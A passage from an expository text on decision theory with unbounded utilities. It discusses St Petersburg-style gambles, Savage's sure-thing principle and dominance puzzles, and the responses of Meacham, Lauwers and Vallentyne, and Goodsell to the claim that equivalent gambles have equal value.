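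The drawback is that Lin's losses no longer count as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this. They regard a ban on unlimited utilities as ad hoc, and they argue that dominance reasoning is unreliable in infinite cases. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever other pieces she takes, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

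They also think that a perfectly rational person can lose money through a series of choices if she cannot bind herself to a plan. In one of their puzzles, Bill Gates holds a lottery ticket and pays a cent to exchange it for another that looks better whatever the first one pays. He then pays a second cent to get the original ticket back, for the same reason, so he has lost two cents even though neither choice seems irrational by itself.

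Russell and Isaacs reply that Eve's situation differs from Lin's. However many pieces Eve takes without being expelled, she could have taken one more, so we can't blame her for choosing a plan that is worse than another. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no plan is certain to turn out better than that. They add that if we can excuse Lin because she couldn't control her later choice, we can also excuse people who violate the sure-thing principle in finite cases.

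This reply is effective against someone who accepts P2 to avoid such losses. It has less force against someone like Allais, who rejects P2 anyway, or against someone who accepts P2 for Samuelson's reason, that only one of the events can occur. That reason supports changing the outcomes that two gambles share, but it doesn't settle whether infinitely many comparisons add up to an overall preference.

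### Giving up equal value

Meacham reports that Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that equivalent gambles can differ in value. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value*, and they rank such gambles partly by the average difference between their payoffs, when that average exists. Nicholas Smith also rejects the claim that equivalent gambles have equal value, because it conflicts with his theory of rational choice.

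Savage's argument that swaps preserve value doesn't rule this out, because turning *X* into *Z* takes infinitely many swaps, and P2 and transitivity guarantee indifference only after a finite number. If utilities are bounded, the remaining swaps eventually involve events too improbable to matter, but with unlimited payoffs they can still matter a great deal.

However, it is hard to find a sensible way for the values to differ. If the agent accepts the premises about differences, the advantages of *X* and *Y* over *Z* must add up to 2. Since *X* and *Y* are mirror images, it is natural to give each an advantage of 1. But *Z* is related in the same way to a St Petersburg gamble that starts with the second toss. *Z* pays 2 if the first toss lands heads, and twice as much as the later gamble if it lands tails. By the same reasoning, *Z* is worth 1 more than the later gamble, and 1,000 more than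 a St Petersburg gamble that starts with toss 1,001. It is hard to believe that the starting toss could matter to someone who cares only about the payoffs.

She also violates stochastic dominance. If we add 1/2 to every payoff of *Z*, the improved gamble stochastically dominates *X*, but she still prefers *X*. So she violates Allais' absolute preference if we read it as stochastic dominance.

### Giving up the premises about differences

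Meacham keeps equal value but denies that we can combine the indifferences as the proof does. *X* − *Z* has unlimited gains and unlimited losses, and it isn't clear how to rank it against getting nothing, even if we make it slightly worse by letting *X* pay 0 instead of 2 when the extra toss lands heads. So the agent may have a preferential gap between *X* − *Z* and getting nothing. If "indifferent" means that the two are equally good, the premise about differences is false. If it only means that she prefers neither, indifference isn't transitive.

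This means giving up the assumption that she can rank any two gambles. A comment in the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* goes further and suggests that someone with unlimited utilities should not claim to have preferences over all probability distributions.

Even without the premises about differences, equal value has odd consequences. Suppose you hold *Z* and can play double or nothing on a fair coin before you learn what it pays. If you accept, you have a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. *Z* itself offers the same chances of 4 or more, but pays 2 where the new gamble pays nothing. So stochastic dominance requires you to refuse, even though double or nothing would be a fair bet once you knew the payoff, whatever it was. Meacham accepts this, and notes that double or nothing can't always be fair when repeated infinitely often,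 because you could start with a certain payoff of 1 and keep betting it until you were certain to have nothing.

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) shows that the agent can rank all these gambles and still value them by their distributions alone. Goodsell assumes that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, never changes the ranking of gambles, and that reversing the sign of every utility reverses the ranking. These assumptions are consistent with unlimited utilities, stochastic dominance and the independence axiom.

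They also determine the value of *X* − *Z*. Subtracting 1 from it in every state leaves a gamble that pays 1 − *Z* on heads and *Z* − 1 on tails. Reversing this gamble's gains and losses leaves its distribution unchanged. The agent can't prefer the gamble to nothing, because she would then have to prefer nothing to its reversal, which is equally good. Nor can she prefer nothing to it, so she must be indifferent. Adding the 1 back makes *X* − *Z* worth exactly 1, even though *X* and *Z* are equally good. In the same way, *Z* − *Y* is worth −1. These values differ by 2, which is what *X* + *Y* − 2*Z* always pays.

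The drawback is that a contract can be worth different amounts depending on what the agent already has. If she has nothing, she should be willing to give up almost 1 unit of utility for a contract that gives her *X* and obliges her to hand over whatever *Z* yields. If she already holds *Z*, the same contract is worth nothing to her, because it would only exchange *Z* for *X*. This is odd, but easier to accept than a preference for gambles that start with an earlier toss.
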